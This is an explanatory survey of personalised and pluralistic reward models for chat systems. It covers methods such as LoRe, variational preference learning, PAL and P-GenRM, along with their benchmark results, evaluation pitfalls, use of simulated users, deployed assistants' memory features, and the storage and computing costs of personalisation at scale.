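*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts a technique from recommender systems. The technique uses a table with a row for each person and a column for each response, where each cell holds the value that the person places on the response. Nearly all the cells are empty. But if everyone's tastes are mixtures of a few shared patterns, which makes the table "low-rank", a few numbers per person are enough to fill in the rest.

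Chat models can write endless responses, so no table could list them all. LoRe replaces the columns with K reward functions that can score any response. The reward for person u is a weighted sum of these scores:

r(x, A, u) = w₁(u) × r₁(x, A) + … + w_K(u) × r_K(x, A)

Everyone shares the same functions, and only the weights differ between people. Each person's weights add up to 1, and none can be negative.

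Suppose one function rewards practical advice and the other rewards sympathy. Response A scores 1.0 on the first and 0.2 on the second, while response B scores 0.3 and 0.9.

| | Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.78 | B, with probability 0.60 |
| Tom | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.36 | A, with probability 0.64 |

The probabilities come from applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the gaps of 0.42 and 0.56. A single reward model that weighted both functions equally would score each response 0.6 and predict that each person is equally likely to prefer either one.

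Fitting takes place in two stages:

1. **Existing raters.** Training adjusts the functions and everyone's weights together, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It averages the loss over each person's comparisons before adding people together, so someone who made 200 comparisons counts no more than someone who made 20.
2. **A newcomer.** The functions stay frozen. Training adjusts only the newcomer's weights, using the same loss on their own comparisons.

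In the experiments, each function was a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model. Bose and colleagues chose the number of functions, K, between 2 and 50, by testing on held-out data. With two functions, only one weight has to be estimated for a new person, because the second is 1 minus the first.

Even one unknown can be hard to estimate from a few ratings. Suppose a newcomer judges ten pairs with the same scores as A and B, and picks the response like B six times. The best-fitting weights are about 0.21 and 0.79, close to Maya's. If the newcomer picks it only four times, the weights swap to 0.79 and 0.21. Because Maya's choices are partly random, she would pick the response like A more often in about 16% of such sets, and the fit would then put most of the weight on the wrong function.

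The functions needn't match traits that people would recognise, such as sympathy. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, developed a similar method without LoRe's limits on the weights. They point out that many sets of functions and weights make identical predictions. For example, doubling one function's scores and halving everyone's weight on it leaves every prediction the same. They also found that training from random starting values was unstable, so they start with a standard factorisation of the table of votes and refine it.

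LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so if every function scores A above B, the model predicts that everyone prefers A. Freedman allows them, so the model can represent a person who dislikes something that others like. But if one set of weights explains all of a person's answers, making those weights larger always improves the fit. Freedman therefore adds a penalty on large weights, which guarantees a single finite solution.

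Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets. These are the results for newcomers:

| Dataset | Comparisons per newcomer | One shared reward model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

PersonalLLM is the weakest evidence because its users are simulated. Each one is a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. The Reddit data comes from real raters, but only 40 of them, and LoRe's lead fell from about six points to two when each rater used for training supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100.

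The PRISM result is surprisingly good, given how little four comparisons reveal about a person, but it may not replicate. When *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran LoRe on PRISM, LoRe correctly predicted 63.1% of newcomers' choices, about one percentage point less than a shared reward model.

### Other ways to represent a person

Researchers have proposed several alternatives, which differ in what they store about each person and in what they have to compute for a newcomer:

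| Method | Stored for each person | Computed for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | A few weights on shared reward functions | The best-fitting weights |
| Variational preference learning | A vector that summarises past choices | One pass of the comparisons through a network |
| PAL | A few weights on shared prototypes | The best-fitting weights |
| SynthesizeMe | A written profile | Several rounds of writing and checking by a language model |
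| EpiPersona | Entries from a shared codebook | The nearest entries to the person's choices |
| Meta reward modelling | Two weights on shared reward functions | One training step from a learned starting point |
| Comparisons in the prompt | The comparisons themselves | Nothing in advance, but the model rereads them for every score |
| Test-time training | Small changes to the reward model | One pass of the comparisons through the reward model |

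*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the earlier methods. An encoder network reads several of a person's comparisons and produces a vector (a list of numbers), which the reward model uses as an extra input when it scores each response. The encoder has already learned from other people how to turn choices into vectors, so it can produce one for a new person without further training.

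The encoder produces a bell curve for each number instead of a single value. A wide curve means the comparisons leave the person's taste uncertain. Training rewards accurate predictions but penalises curves that are far from a standard bell curve, which discourages the encoder from memorising individuals. Distributional preference learning also uses bell curves, but they describe disagreement across a whole population, so they can't show which side a particular person is on.

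Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. In one dataset, two types of user agreed on the best and worst of four pets but disagreed about the middle two. On the disputed pairs, the personalised reward model was right every time, compared with 63% for an ordinary one. In a harder test, one type of user preferred helpful answers and another preferred honest ones. The personalised model's accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% for the ordinary one. With four types of user, the figures were 61% and 53%.

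These tests are unusually favourable to personalisation because the researchers removed pairs on which all the simulated users agreed. Real people agree about many responses, so there is less to gain from personalisation. Bose and colleagues also found that giving the encoder more of a newcomer's comparisons hardly improved its predictions, because the vector barely changed.

Poddar and colleagues also found it hard to train one policy for many users, because some users' scores covered a much wider range than others'. They replaced each score with the average chance that the user would prefer that response to others in the data, which amounts to a personal Borda count. This put all users' scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and improved results in simulated robot tasks.

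*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) instead builds on the psychologist Clyde Coombs's suggestion that each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever option lies closer to it. It models each ideal point as a weighted mix of a few shared prototypes.

Suppose length is all that matters, and the two prototypes are answers of 100 and 500 words. A person with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal length of 200 words. They prefer a 250-word answer to a 100-word one, and a 100-word answer to a 500-word one. A weighted sum of "longer is better" and "shorter is better" can't represent this person, because it always favours one extreme. (PAL's real points have hundreds of dimensions, and none of them has a label.)

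PAL also has a simple way to handle the cold-start problem, where there is little or no feedback from a person. Until a new user has made any comparisons, PAL can use the average of existing users' ideal points.

Chen and colleagues report that PAL was about as accurate as strong existing reward models on summaries and AI-generated images, although it added only a small network to a frozen model. This shows that PAL is efficient, but it isn't good evidence that PAL can personalise. They argue that many preference datasets are a poor test of personalisation, because rigid instructions remove most of the differences between raters.

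### Written profiles and shared personas

A profile can also be ordinary text. In *SynthesizeMe!* by Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), a language model generates explanations for a person's choices, checks them against the person's other choices, and writes a description of the person. This description goes into the prompt of a model that predicts which response the person would prefer.

Users can read and correct a text description of their preferences, which they can't do with a vector. But a short description loses detail, and a general statement may not apply to every conversation. Someone who wants brief answers about software may want a long, patient answer about a bereavement.

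Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to separate a person's lasting traits from the circumstances of each choice in *EpiPersona*. A language model encodes the likely reason behind a choice as a vector, and the method replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a codebook shared by all users. If one person chooses a concise answer about work and another chooses one about shopping, both choices could lead to the same entry. Training also adjusts the codebook, so its entries come from the data rather than from a list of traits written in advance.

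The model predicts a new choice by combining the person's entries with the current conversation. One version gives each response a score. The other writes a description of what this person would want in this conversation, and a separate model uses it to judge the responses.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues tested both versions on people and conversations not used in training. On PRISM, the version that writes descriptions reached 59.4%, compared with 56.3% for the same judge without personal information and 57.2% with a SynthesizeMe profile. The version that gives scores reached 60.2%, compared with 56.6% for a shared reward model, but this lead shrank to about 1.4 points when both used a larger language model.

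When a conversation differed a lot from a person's earlier ones, accuracy fell by about 4 points for EpiPersona and by 14 to 18 points for SynthesizeMe and another method that writes profiles. This suggests that written profiles partly record the topics a person discussed, which is less useful when the subject changes.

### Learning a starting point

Cai and colleagues keep LoRe's weighted sum but change the training. Their method, meta reward modelling, uses meta-learning, which means training a model so that it can adapt quickly to a new task. Here, each person is a task:

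1. Start from a set of weights that everyone shares, and take one training step on a tenth of a person's comparisons.
2. Use the adjusted weights to predict the person's other comparisons.
3. Change the starting weights and the reward functions to reduce the errors in those predictions, then repeat with other people.

LoRe looks for functions and weights that explain the existing data. Meta reward modelling looks for a starting point from which one step on a few comparisons gives good predictions about the rest, which is the situation that a newcomer presents. For a single comparison, that step is

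new weights = starting weights + α × (1 − P(chosen over rejected)) × (scores of chosen − scores of rejected)

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose the starting weights are 0.5 and 0.5, α is 1, and a newcomer picks response B over A from the earlier example. The model had predicted a 50% chance of this, and B's scores differ from A's by −0.7 and +0.7. The new weights are 0.15 and 0.85, and the predicted chance of choosing B rises to 62%.

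In practice the step is much smaller, with α at 0.001 on PRISM. This keeps newcomers close to the average, much as partial pooling does for small groups. Some of the method's accuracy may therefore come from better shared functions instead of personal weights. But the weights must contribute something, because predictions improved as newcomers supplied more comparisons.

The method predicted 64.9% of choices on PRISM, compared with 64.4% for a shared reward model, and 68.8% on the Reddit summaries, compared with 67.8%. The paper's best figure for PRISM is 65.3%, but that version started from a newer base model, which the shared reward model doesn't seem to have used. When the researchers fitted each person's weights independently, without meta-learning, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below the shared model's. Learning the starting point therefore helps mostly by preventing the loss of accuracy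 that personalising from so little data would otherwise cause.

Cai and colleagues also give more weight in training to people whose choices remain hard to predict after the step. For the tenth of PRISM newcomers with the least accurate predictions, this raised accuracy from 37.2% to 37.9%, still well below chance. Luck could explain much of this low figure. If the model were 65% accurate for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, the tenth with the worst results would still average about 37%.

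### Past comparisons in the prompt

The easiest method to set up is to paste a person's past comparisons into the prompt, mark which response they chose in each, and ask the model to score a new response. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found that reward models trained to work this way largely fail to use the most important information, which is the person's choice in each comparison.

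They tested this by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the history and leaving the text unchanged. The new history described a person with the opposite tastes, so many predictions should have reversed. But 86% of the predictions that had been correct before the swap stayed the same.

The models did make some use of the history. In one simulated dataset, adding it raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on its training examples from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new examples was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned shortcuts, such as recognising a user by the questions they had asked. Such shortcuts work on training examples but don't help predict how someone will judge a new pair. Rewording the prompt didn't solve the problem.

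Their alternative is a form of test-time training, which changes part of a model's parameters while the model is in use. For each past comparison, the method takes the reward model's internal representations of the two responses and subtracts the rejected one from the chosen one. It uses the differences to adjust a few layers of the network. In a simplified version with one adjusted layer, the effect on a new response is easy to state:

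change in score ∝ sum over past comparisons of (similarity to the chosen response − similarity to the rejected response)

Suppose a person chose a response with representation (1.0, 0.2) over one with (0.3, 0.9), so the difference is (0.7, −0.7). A new response at (0.8, 0.4) then gains 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 points before scaling, and one at (0.4, 0.8) loses 0.28. Swapping the labels reverses both changes, so the adjustment always depends on which response the person chose. In the experiments, swapping the labels changed 78% of correct predictions. It doesn't have to change every prediction, because each response also has a score that doesn't depend on the history.

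The changes to each layer depend only on the sum of these differences, so a developer could store that sum for each person instead of a whole set of altered parameters. One drawback is that ten nearly identical comparisons shift the scores ten times as far as one, even if the model already predicts them correctly. The step in meta reward modelling avoids this because it shrinks as predictions improve.

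Wang and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of simulated users. These are the results for the small Qwen model:

| Method | Two types of user | Four types of user | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Comparisons in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Meta reward modelling | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Test-time training | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

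The experiments used models with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The result is a reason to run the label-swapping test on larger models, but not to assume they fail it, because they may be much better at reading a list of past choices. The test is easy to run and can reveal a flaw that doesn't show up when accuracy is measured on familiar users.

### Choosing what to ask a newcomer

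A new user's comparisons are more useful if the developer asks about options that users rank differently. In the pet example, all users agree on the best and worst pets, so asking about those doesn't help identify the user's type. A single question about the middle two is enough to identify it.

Poddar and colleagues automated this choice by picking the questions whose answers would most reduce the uncertainty in a person's vector. In simulated robot tasks, the method reached the same performance with half as many questions. They suggested using it with chat models but didn't test that.

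Shenfeld and colleagues did apply active questioning to chat responses. Let d be the list of differences between two responses' scores on the shared functions. The method asks about the pair with the largest value of

√(dᵀH⁻¹d), where H = cI + sum over past questions of p(1 − p)ddᵀ

Here p is the predicted chance of choosing the first response in a past question, c is the strength of a penalty on large weights, and I is the identity matrix. H measures how much information the past questions give about each weight. The whole expression measures the remaining uncertainty in the predicted gap between the two responses.

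Suppose there are two functions, and a newcomer has answered ten questions in which the responses differed by one point on the first function and not at all on the second. Both entries of H started at c, which is 0.5 here. If each p was 0.5, each question added 0.25 to the first entry, so it is now 3 and the second is still 0.5. Another such question has an uncertainty of √(1/3), or 0.58. A question in which the responses differ by one point on only the second function has an uncertainty of √(1/0.5), or 1.41, so the method selects that question next.

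This differs from asking about pairs where the predicted choice is close to 50–50. Someone who doesn't care about the first function will keep choosing each option about half the time on such pairs, however many they see. The formula selects other pairs instead, because each answer still adds to H.

The method has a language model write a pair of responses instead of searching a dataset for a suitable one. It steers one response towards high scores in the most uncertain direction and the other towards low scores.

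Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to estimate a person's weights. With simulated users, their method beat a standard reward model after five answers per user. In a test with real users, people preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. This could be because the responses fitted each person's preferences, or because most people would like them better anyway. A stricter test would also show each person responses fitted to somebody else.

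Well-chosen questions can't remove the randomness in people's answers. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is what would result if raters picked the response they really preferred 80% of the time. With 80% accuracy, the majority of five answers about a single either-or preference, such as brief or detailed, would be right 94% of the time. Ten questions would therefore settle about two such preferences.

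## How well do personalised and pluralistic reward models work?

Personalised reward models usually predict real people's choices only a few percentage points more accurately than an ordinary reward model does, and sometimes less accurately. Gains on simulated users are often much larger, partly because real people are inconsistent. The repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that raters pick the response they really prefer only about 80% of the time. If so, even a perfect model of their tastes would predict only about 80% of their choices, so a model with 65% accuracy is only about 15 points below the maximum.

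### What a fair test needs

A personalised reward model can score well without learning anything about personal taste. If a person's comparisons appear in both the training and the test data, the model's predictions may rely on the subjects that person asks about. If the same prompts appear in both, the predictions may repeat which response won in training. A fair test therefore uses new people and new prompts. Wu and Bodhwani add that new questions, new groups and new combinations of traits each test a different ability. For example, a model that predicts the preferences of older people and of women well may still fail to predict those of older women.

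Evaluations should compare a personalised reward model with a good ordinary one trained on similar data. Otherwise, the personalised model may score higher just because it has learned what raters like in general. They should also test the model with real users, because simulated users have only the preferences that a researcher or a model wrote down. They should report results for subgroups too, because a good average can hide a group that the model serves badly.

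### Gains over an ordinary reward model

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, compared several methods on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between unnamed chat models. They used versions of both datasets that the SynthesizeMe researchers had filtered to keep users and comparisons suited to personalisation. These are the results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

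| Method | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model | 63.3% | 67.2% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 57.3% | 57.9% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 57.3% |
| Bradley–Terry with SynthesizeMe profiles | 62.8% | 69.8% |
| P-GenRM | 65.3% | 72.7% |
| P-GenRM, average of 24 scorings | 68.1% | 75.9% |

Three of the older personalised methods did 5 to 7 points worse than the ordinary reward model on PRISM, even on data filtered to suit them. The ordinary model may have had an advantage because it was trained on the unfiltered data.

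P-GenRM, the new method, describes what a person probably wants in the current conversation, turns the description into weighted criteria, and scores each response against them. It beat the ordinary reward model by 2 points on PRISM. Combining 16 such scorings with eight based on the histories of similar users raises the lead to almost 5 points (last row).

Personalisation may not account for all of this lead. P-GenRM was trained partly on evaluations written by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and it reasons in text before scoring. Neither is true of the ordinary model. Averaging 24 scorings would probably also help a model that had no information about the user. But the person's own history does seem to contribute, since accuracy on PRISM fell to 57.7% when Zhang, Lin and colleagues used only the histories of eight similar users.

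The gains from meta reward modelling and EpiPersona on PRISM were similarly small, and LoRe's larger gain didn't replicate. PRISM may understate what personalisation can do because it has so few comparisons per rater. Community Alignment, which has more than three times as many, would be a better test.

### A benchmark built from personal requirements

When a reward model mispredicts a rating in PRISM, we can't tell whether the model is wrong or the rating was careless. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which the reason for each preference is known. It has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different person. The questions come from LaMP-QA, which lists about five points that each asker wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers these points and another that avoids them. A reward model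 is correct if it picks the first.

Five people rated the answers from 1 to 5. The chosen answers averaged about 4.9 for covering the asker's points, and the rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected answers were also somewhat less helpful in general, at 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0, although Ma and colleagues conclude that the answers in each pair differ only in how well they suit the person. An answer that avoids what the asker wanted will often leave out something that anyone would want. In one pair, about a problem at work, the asker's points included communicating with a supervisor, and the rejected answer discussed technical details instead. A reward model can pick the better answer in such a pair without any information about the asker.

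The best accuracy was 75.94%, which Gemini 3 Flash achieved on the lifestyle questions. (Its average over all the questions was 74.8%.) The model had no information about the askers, so the 75.94% measures how often general good sense picks the right answer, not how well the model personalises.

When the researchers gave Gemini the asker's points, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. They see this gain of more than 20 percentage points as room for better personalisation. Some of it is probably out of reach, because the points are effectively the answer key, and nobody could work out all of them from a person's earlier posts. Adding those posts to the prompt lowered accuracy. Training a separate model to guess the asker's points and giving its guesses to the reward model restored the original accuracy and often improved on it.

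Later scores are no higher. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports 73.3% for a small evaluator that reads the responses, then writes yes-or-no criteria for judging them, compared with 68.6% for a reward model with 70 billion parameters. Neither comparison includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

Ma and colleagues' results also show how a weak baseline can mislead. They trained several kinds of reward model on Chatbot Arena data, using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. With the larger Llama, variational preference learning with a user profile beat a Bradley–Terry model without one by 3 to 13 points. With the smaller Llama, the Bradley–Terry model scored 69–71% and beat variational preference learning by 13 to 15 points. A test on the larger Llama alone would have credited personalisation with a gain that came from a poor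 baseline. However, variational preference learning was at a disadvantage in both comparisons, because it normally learns from a person's past comparisons and here it had only a text profile.

### Does a higher score lead to better responses?

A reward model is useful only if it helps a chat model give better answers. Ma and colleagues tested whether six ordinary reward models do this. In one experiment, each reward model picked the best of 16 responses from a very small Qwen model. In another, each provided the reward for training that Qwen model. Another model judged how well the answers covered the askers' points.

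The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these results was 0.26 for selecting responses and 0.37 for training. The filtered versions of PRISM and Chatbot Arena had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. With only six reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance, though the researchers call their benchmark's correlation strong. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy, a small InternLM2, led to the second-best answers in both experiments.

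The training experiment also omitted the usual limit on how far the policy can move from the original model, which may be why two of the six trained policies were worse than that model.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) also tests selection, by comparing the selected text with what the person really wrote. It uses ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. On nine datasets, including tweets, news and product reviews, the texts chosen by a personalised ranking model scored higher than those chosen by four general reward models. On most of these datasets, the text a general reward model chose from 64 candidates scored no higher than a single candidate would have, and sometimes scored lower. Comparing texts in this way avoids the need for a judge, but a text that resembles someone's own writing isn't necessarily what they want from a chatbot.

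### What reward models memorise

A reward model can also gain accuracy by learning quirks of a dataset. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such shortcuts in ordinary reward models trained on PRISM and on English conversations from Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained a small Llama model 25 times on different subsets of the raters. Each rater's comparisons were in the training data 20 times and held out five times. For each comparison, they then calculated

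memorisation = average P(chosen over rejected) when in training − average P(chosen over rejected) when held out

If the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.90 when that comparison is in its training data and 0.55 when it isn't, the memorisation score is 0.35. A high score means the model has learned the answer to that comparison without learning a rule that would predict it.

In PRISM, the strongest influence was which of the 21 chat models had written each response. The reward models learned to favour the style of popular chat models, and did badly on new comparisons in which the rater had preferred a less popular one. They also favoured long responses and ones that complied with the request, and had to memorise the exceptions. This is partly justified, because people often do prefer such responses. But an ordinary reward model will tend to mispredict the preferences of someone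 who likes brief answers, and a personalised one should help exactly that sort of person.

In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on new comparisons from raters with at most a secondary education. Neither the raters' English nor the subjects they discussed explained the difference. Almost all of these raters came from a second wave of recruitment, which Meta's researchers added to include more people with less education. The cause could therefore be education or something else about that wave.

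Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on whole groups of raters, or on responses from chat models, that were left out of training. A random split of PRISM puts responses from the same 21 chat models in both the training and test sets, so part of any score on PRISM may come from recognising those models. The study found associations but did not establish causes, and its estimates are rough because each comparison has only five held-out results. A partial repeat with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions.

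### Measuring results for groups

Accuracy is a natural measure for a personalised reward model, because each prediction is right or wrong. A pluralistic reward model may instead predict what share of people will choose each answer. A common way to score such predictions is the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × sum over answers of |predicted share − actual share|

The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two sets of answers don't overlap. In the earlier example of two equal groups, 80% of one and 20% of the other say yes. A model that swaps their answers has an overall distance of 0, but a distance of ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6 within each group. A model that ignored the groups and predicted 50% for both would have a distance of 0.3 within each, so the model that swaps the answers is worse than one with no information about groups.

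The total variation distance can also hide a missing answer. In this example, both models have the same distance from people's real choices:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 20% | 10% | – | – |
| First model | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| Second model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.007 |

The first model never gives an answer that one person in ten would choose. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, is almost six times larger. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking rare answers separately, whichever measure a researcher uses.

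Small groups make all these measures unreliable. Even a perfect prediction for an evenly split group would differ by an average of 0.16 from the split in a sample of six people, so smaller differences between methods would mean little.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues divided PRISM's users into 50 clusters with similar inferred preferences, and P-GenRM's accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across them. The standard deviation was 4 percentage points, about what chance would produce with roughly 100 comparisons per cluster. Average accuracy was almost the same whether they weighted every cluster or every comparison equally, so small clusters did not do noticeably worse. But the clusters came from the model's own descriptions of people, so this doesn't show that it works equally well for people of different ages or religions.

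### Can simulated users and model judges stand in for people?

*COPE* (2026), which personalises a model over 51 interactions per user, gives practical reasons for using simulated users. Recruiting many people for that long would be expensive, and the researchers would have to protect a growing record of each person. Simulated users also make methods easier to compare, because each has a hidden profile and judges responses by fixed criteria. They are a good way to check whether a method can find a preference that is known to exist, but they can't show whether real people's preferences are as clear or as stable. The researchers leave tests with real users to future work.

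*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), a study from Illinois and Carnegie Mellon, used 550 real conversations from 50 users to measure what simulation misses. It divided personalisation into three steps: working out facts about a user, deciding which are relevant to a new prompt, and using them in a response. Three hired raters checked each step.

Models made more mistakes about real users than about simulated ones. The raters doubted or rejected an additional 22% of the facts a model had inferred from real conversations. The most common error was overgeneralising, such as deciding that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. One of the three simulated datasets in this comparison was PersonaLens, which also supplied the users for *COPE*.

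Models also marked 40–60% of these facts as relevant to a new prompt, while each rater marked about 20%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.60 among the models, 0.43 among the raters, and only 0.30 between models and raters. Agreement between several model judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

In the last step, five models wrote responses using only facts that most of the raters had found relevant. The raters judged 54.6% of these responses to be equal to or worse than a generic one, but their average rating was 3.18 on a five-point scale where 3 means no preference, so personalisation helped slightly overall. The same five models, acting as judges, gave higher average ratings, from 3.41 to 4.02.

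The model judges' ratings had correlations of 0.11 to 0.38 with the human raters' average, and reward models trained on the human ratings reached about 0.3. The raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.325 with one another, so a fourth rater's scores would have a correlation of about 0.44 with the average of the other three. The best model judges were therefore not much worse than another hired rater at ranking responses, though they exaggerated how much personalisation helped.

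Some of the judges also rewarded responses for mentioning a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", but the raters hardly cared about this. A chat model trained on those judges' scores could learn to mention personal details without making its answers more useful.

Giving a judge examples of one rater's past choices helps only a little. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports average gains over a generic judge of 2.8 points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness. For most raters, the judge did better with their own examples than with someone else's, so it learned something about the individual.

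The hired raters in the study by Zhang, Liu and August also stood in for users. They judged what would suit people they knew only through a list of facts, and the users themselves never saw the responses. A rater might see no point in a personal touch that the user would value, or accept one that the user would find intrusive.

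## What does it take to personalise a model for millions of users?

A company with a popular chatbot can learn directly from its users instead of from hired raters. But users rarely stop to compare two responses, because they are trying to get something done. The company has to infer their preferences from their behaviour, store them for each user, and apply them without making replies too slow or expensive.

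### What happens to one user's feedback

Suppose Elena uses a chatbot to plan meals and write emails. She leaves several kinds of evidence about what she likes:

| What Elena does | What it suggests | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for short answers in her settings | She likes brevity | She may want detail on some subjects |
| Mentions that she is vegetarian | Recipes should contain no meat | She may be cooking for someone else |
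| Gives a recipe a thumbs-up | The response was good | She saw no alternative |
| Regenerates a reply | She disliked the first version | She may just want another idea |
| Edits a drafted email | She prefers her version | She may only have corrected a date |

The company can turn this evidence into a written profile, a few numbers such as LoRe's weights, or an adapter, which is a small set of changes to a model's weights. The profile goes into the chat model's prompt. A reward model can use the numbers to rank several drafts for Elena, and the adapter changes the chat model whenever she uses it.

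### What deployed assistants do

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini personalise replies by giving the model information about the user as text. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can use past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions and, for some users, files and connected apps. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes a background process that combines many conversations into a profile and revises it over time. Users can correct a summary of the profile, though the summary leaves some things out. They can also mark whether a remembered source was relevant to a reply.

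Claude stores its memory as separate topics that users can read, edit or delete. Memory is on by default for consumer plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Gemini can retrieve details from Gmail, Google Photos and other Google services if the user connects them. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that one person's emails and photos often far exceed what the model can read at once, so the system selects relevant pieces for each request.

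Thumbs ratings can instead help train the model that everyone uses. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating a response allows the company to train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic keeps rated conversations for up to five years. It unlinks the feedback from the user's ID before using it and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects Elena's privacy, but means her ratings can't help fit a reward model to her.

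Meta used the hearts that people add to Meta AI's responses to train a reward model, which predicts the chance that a response will get a heart (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). They used it alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety to train one chat model for everyone, rather than personalising it for each user.

None of these companies' accounts describes a reward model fitted to each user or a separate adapter for each user. The evidence for those methods comes from research papers.

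### Storage and computing costs

The storage needed for a profile depends mostly on its form:

| Stored for each user | Size | Total for a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Eight 16-bit numbers | 16 bytes | 16 gigabytes |
| A written profile of 2,000 characters | About 2 kilobytes | 2 terabytes |
| A small adapter | 6.2 megabytes | 6.2 petabytes |
| A larger adapter | 20 megabytes | 20 petabytes |

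The first total would fit on a laptop, while the last would fill a thousand 20-terabyte disks. The 6.2-megabyte figure comes from *SPRInG* (2026), a method that keeps updating each user's adapter and stores another 0.3 megabytes of past text.

The eight numbers come from *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026), which examined how much of a personal adapter is specific to its user. It compared adapters trained separately for different users on tasks such as tagging films. Measured by squared size, 32 patterns of change learned from one group of users captured 54–68% of the changes in other users' adapters, while random patterns captured less than 1%.

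Their method, LINEUP, therefore learns a bank of shared adjustments. It chooses among them using the person's history and current request, then fits eight numbers to that person, compared with 4.19 million for the private adapter it was tested against. The eight numbers take up 16 bytes, but the system also needs the user's history or a summary of it, so the full record is larger. LINEUP beat every competing method on all six tasks, but none of the tasks involved predicting which chat response someone would prefer.

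A large company could afford 20 petabytes of storage, but loading the right adapter into a processor's memory for each request may be harder. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports that loading an adapter took 4.4 seconds on average in a working image-generation service. Requests took 39.2 seconds with one adapter and 23.6 seconds without. Chat models work differently, and a server can load an adapter in advance, but even a few seconds' delay is much more noticeable in a conversation.

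Ranking drafts avoids separate adapters but uses more computation. The work needed to write or score a word is roughly proportional to the model's size. Suppose the chat model has 70 billion parameters and the reward model has 8 billion, as in Meta's experiment. Ignoring the cost of reading the prompt, a single reply costs 70 units. Four ranked drafts cost

4 × (70 + 8) = 312 units

or about 4.5 times as much. Most of the increase comes from writing the extra drafts, so a smaller reward model wouldn't save much. The user also has to wait for complete drafts, instead of reading the reply as the model writes it. A reward model that reasons in text costs far more. P-GenRM's best results averaged 24 scorings, which would mean 96 for four drafts if it scored each draft separately.

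A company can avoid this cost by using the reward model only in training. Each of Meta's training runs took 256 processors one to two days, or up to about 12,300 processor-hours. Spread over 100 million users, that is less than half a second of processor time per user. A separate run for every user would be far too expensive.

Written profiles also take computation to maintain. OpenAI began offering its new memory system to free users only after cutting the computation needed to serve them about fivefold.

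### Serving someone new

Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart. At that rate, someone who reads 20 replies a day would take about 500 days to leave ten hearts. Shenfeld and colleagues found that ten to twenty well-chosen comparisons may be enough to fit a user's personal weights, but a product that waits for people to volunteer ratings could take years to collect that many.

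This is a good reason to begin with text. The system can use a statement like "I'm vegetarian" immediately, without a reward model having to infer it from clicks. Claude also has an experimental feature for importing memories from other assistants, and Gemini can use years of existing email. Both give the system information about the user from the start, but they also bring in old mistakes and outdated facts.

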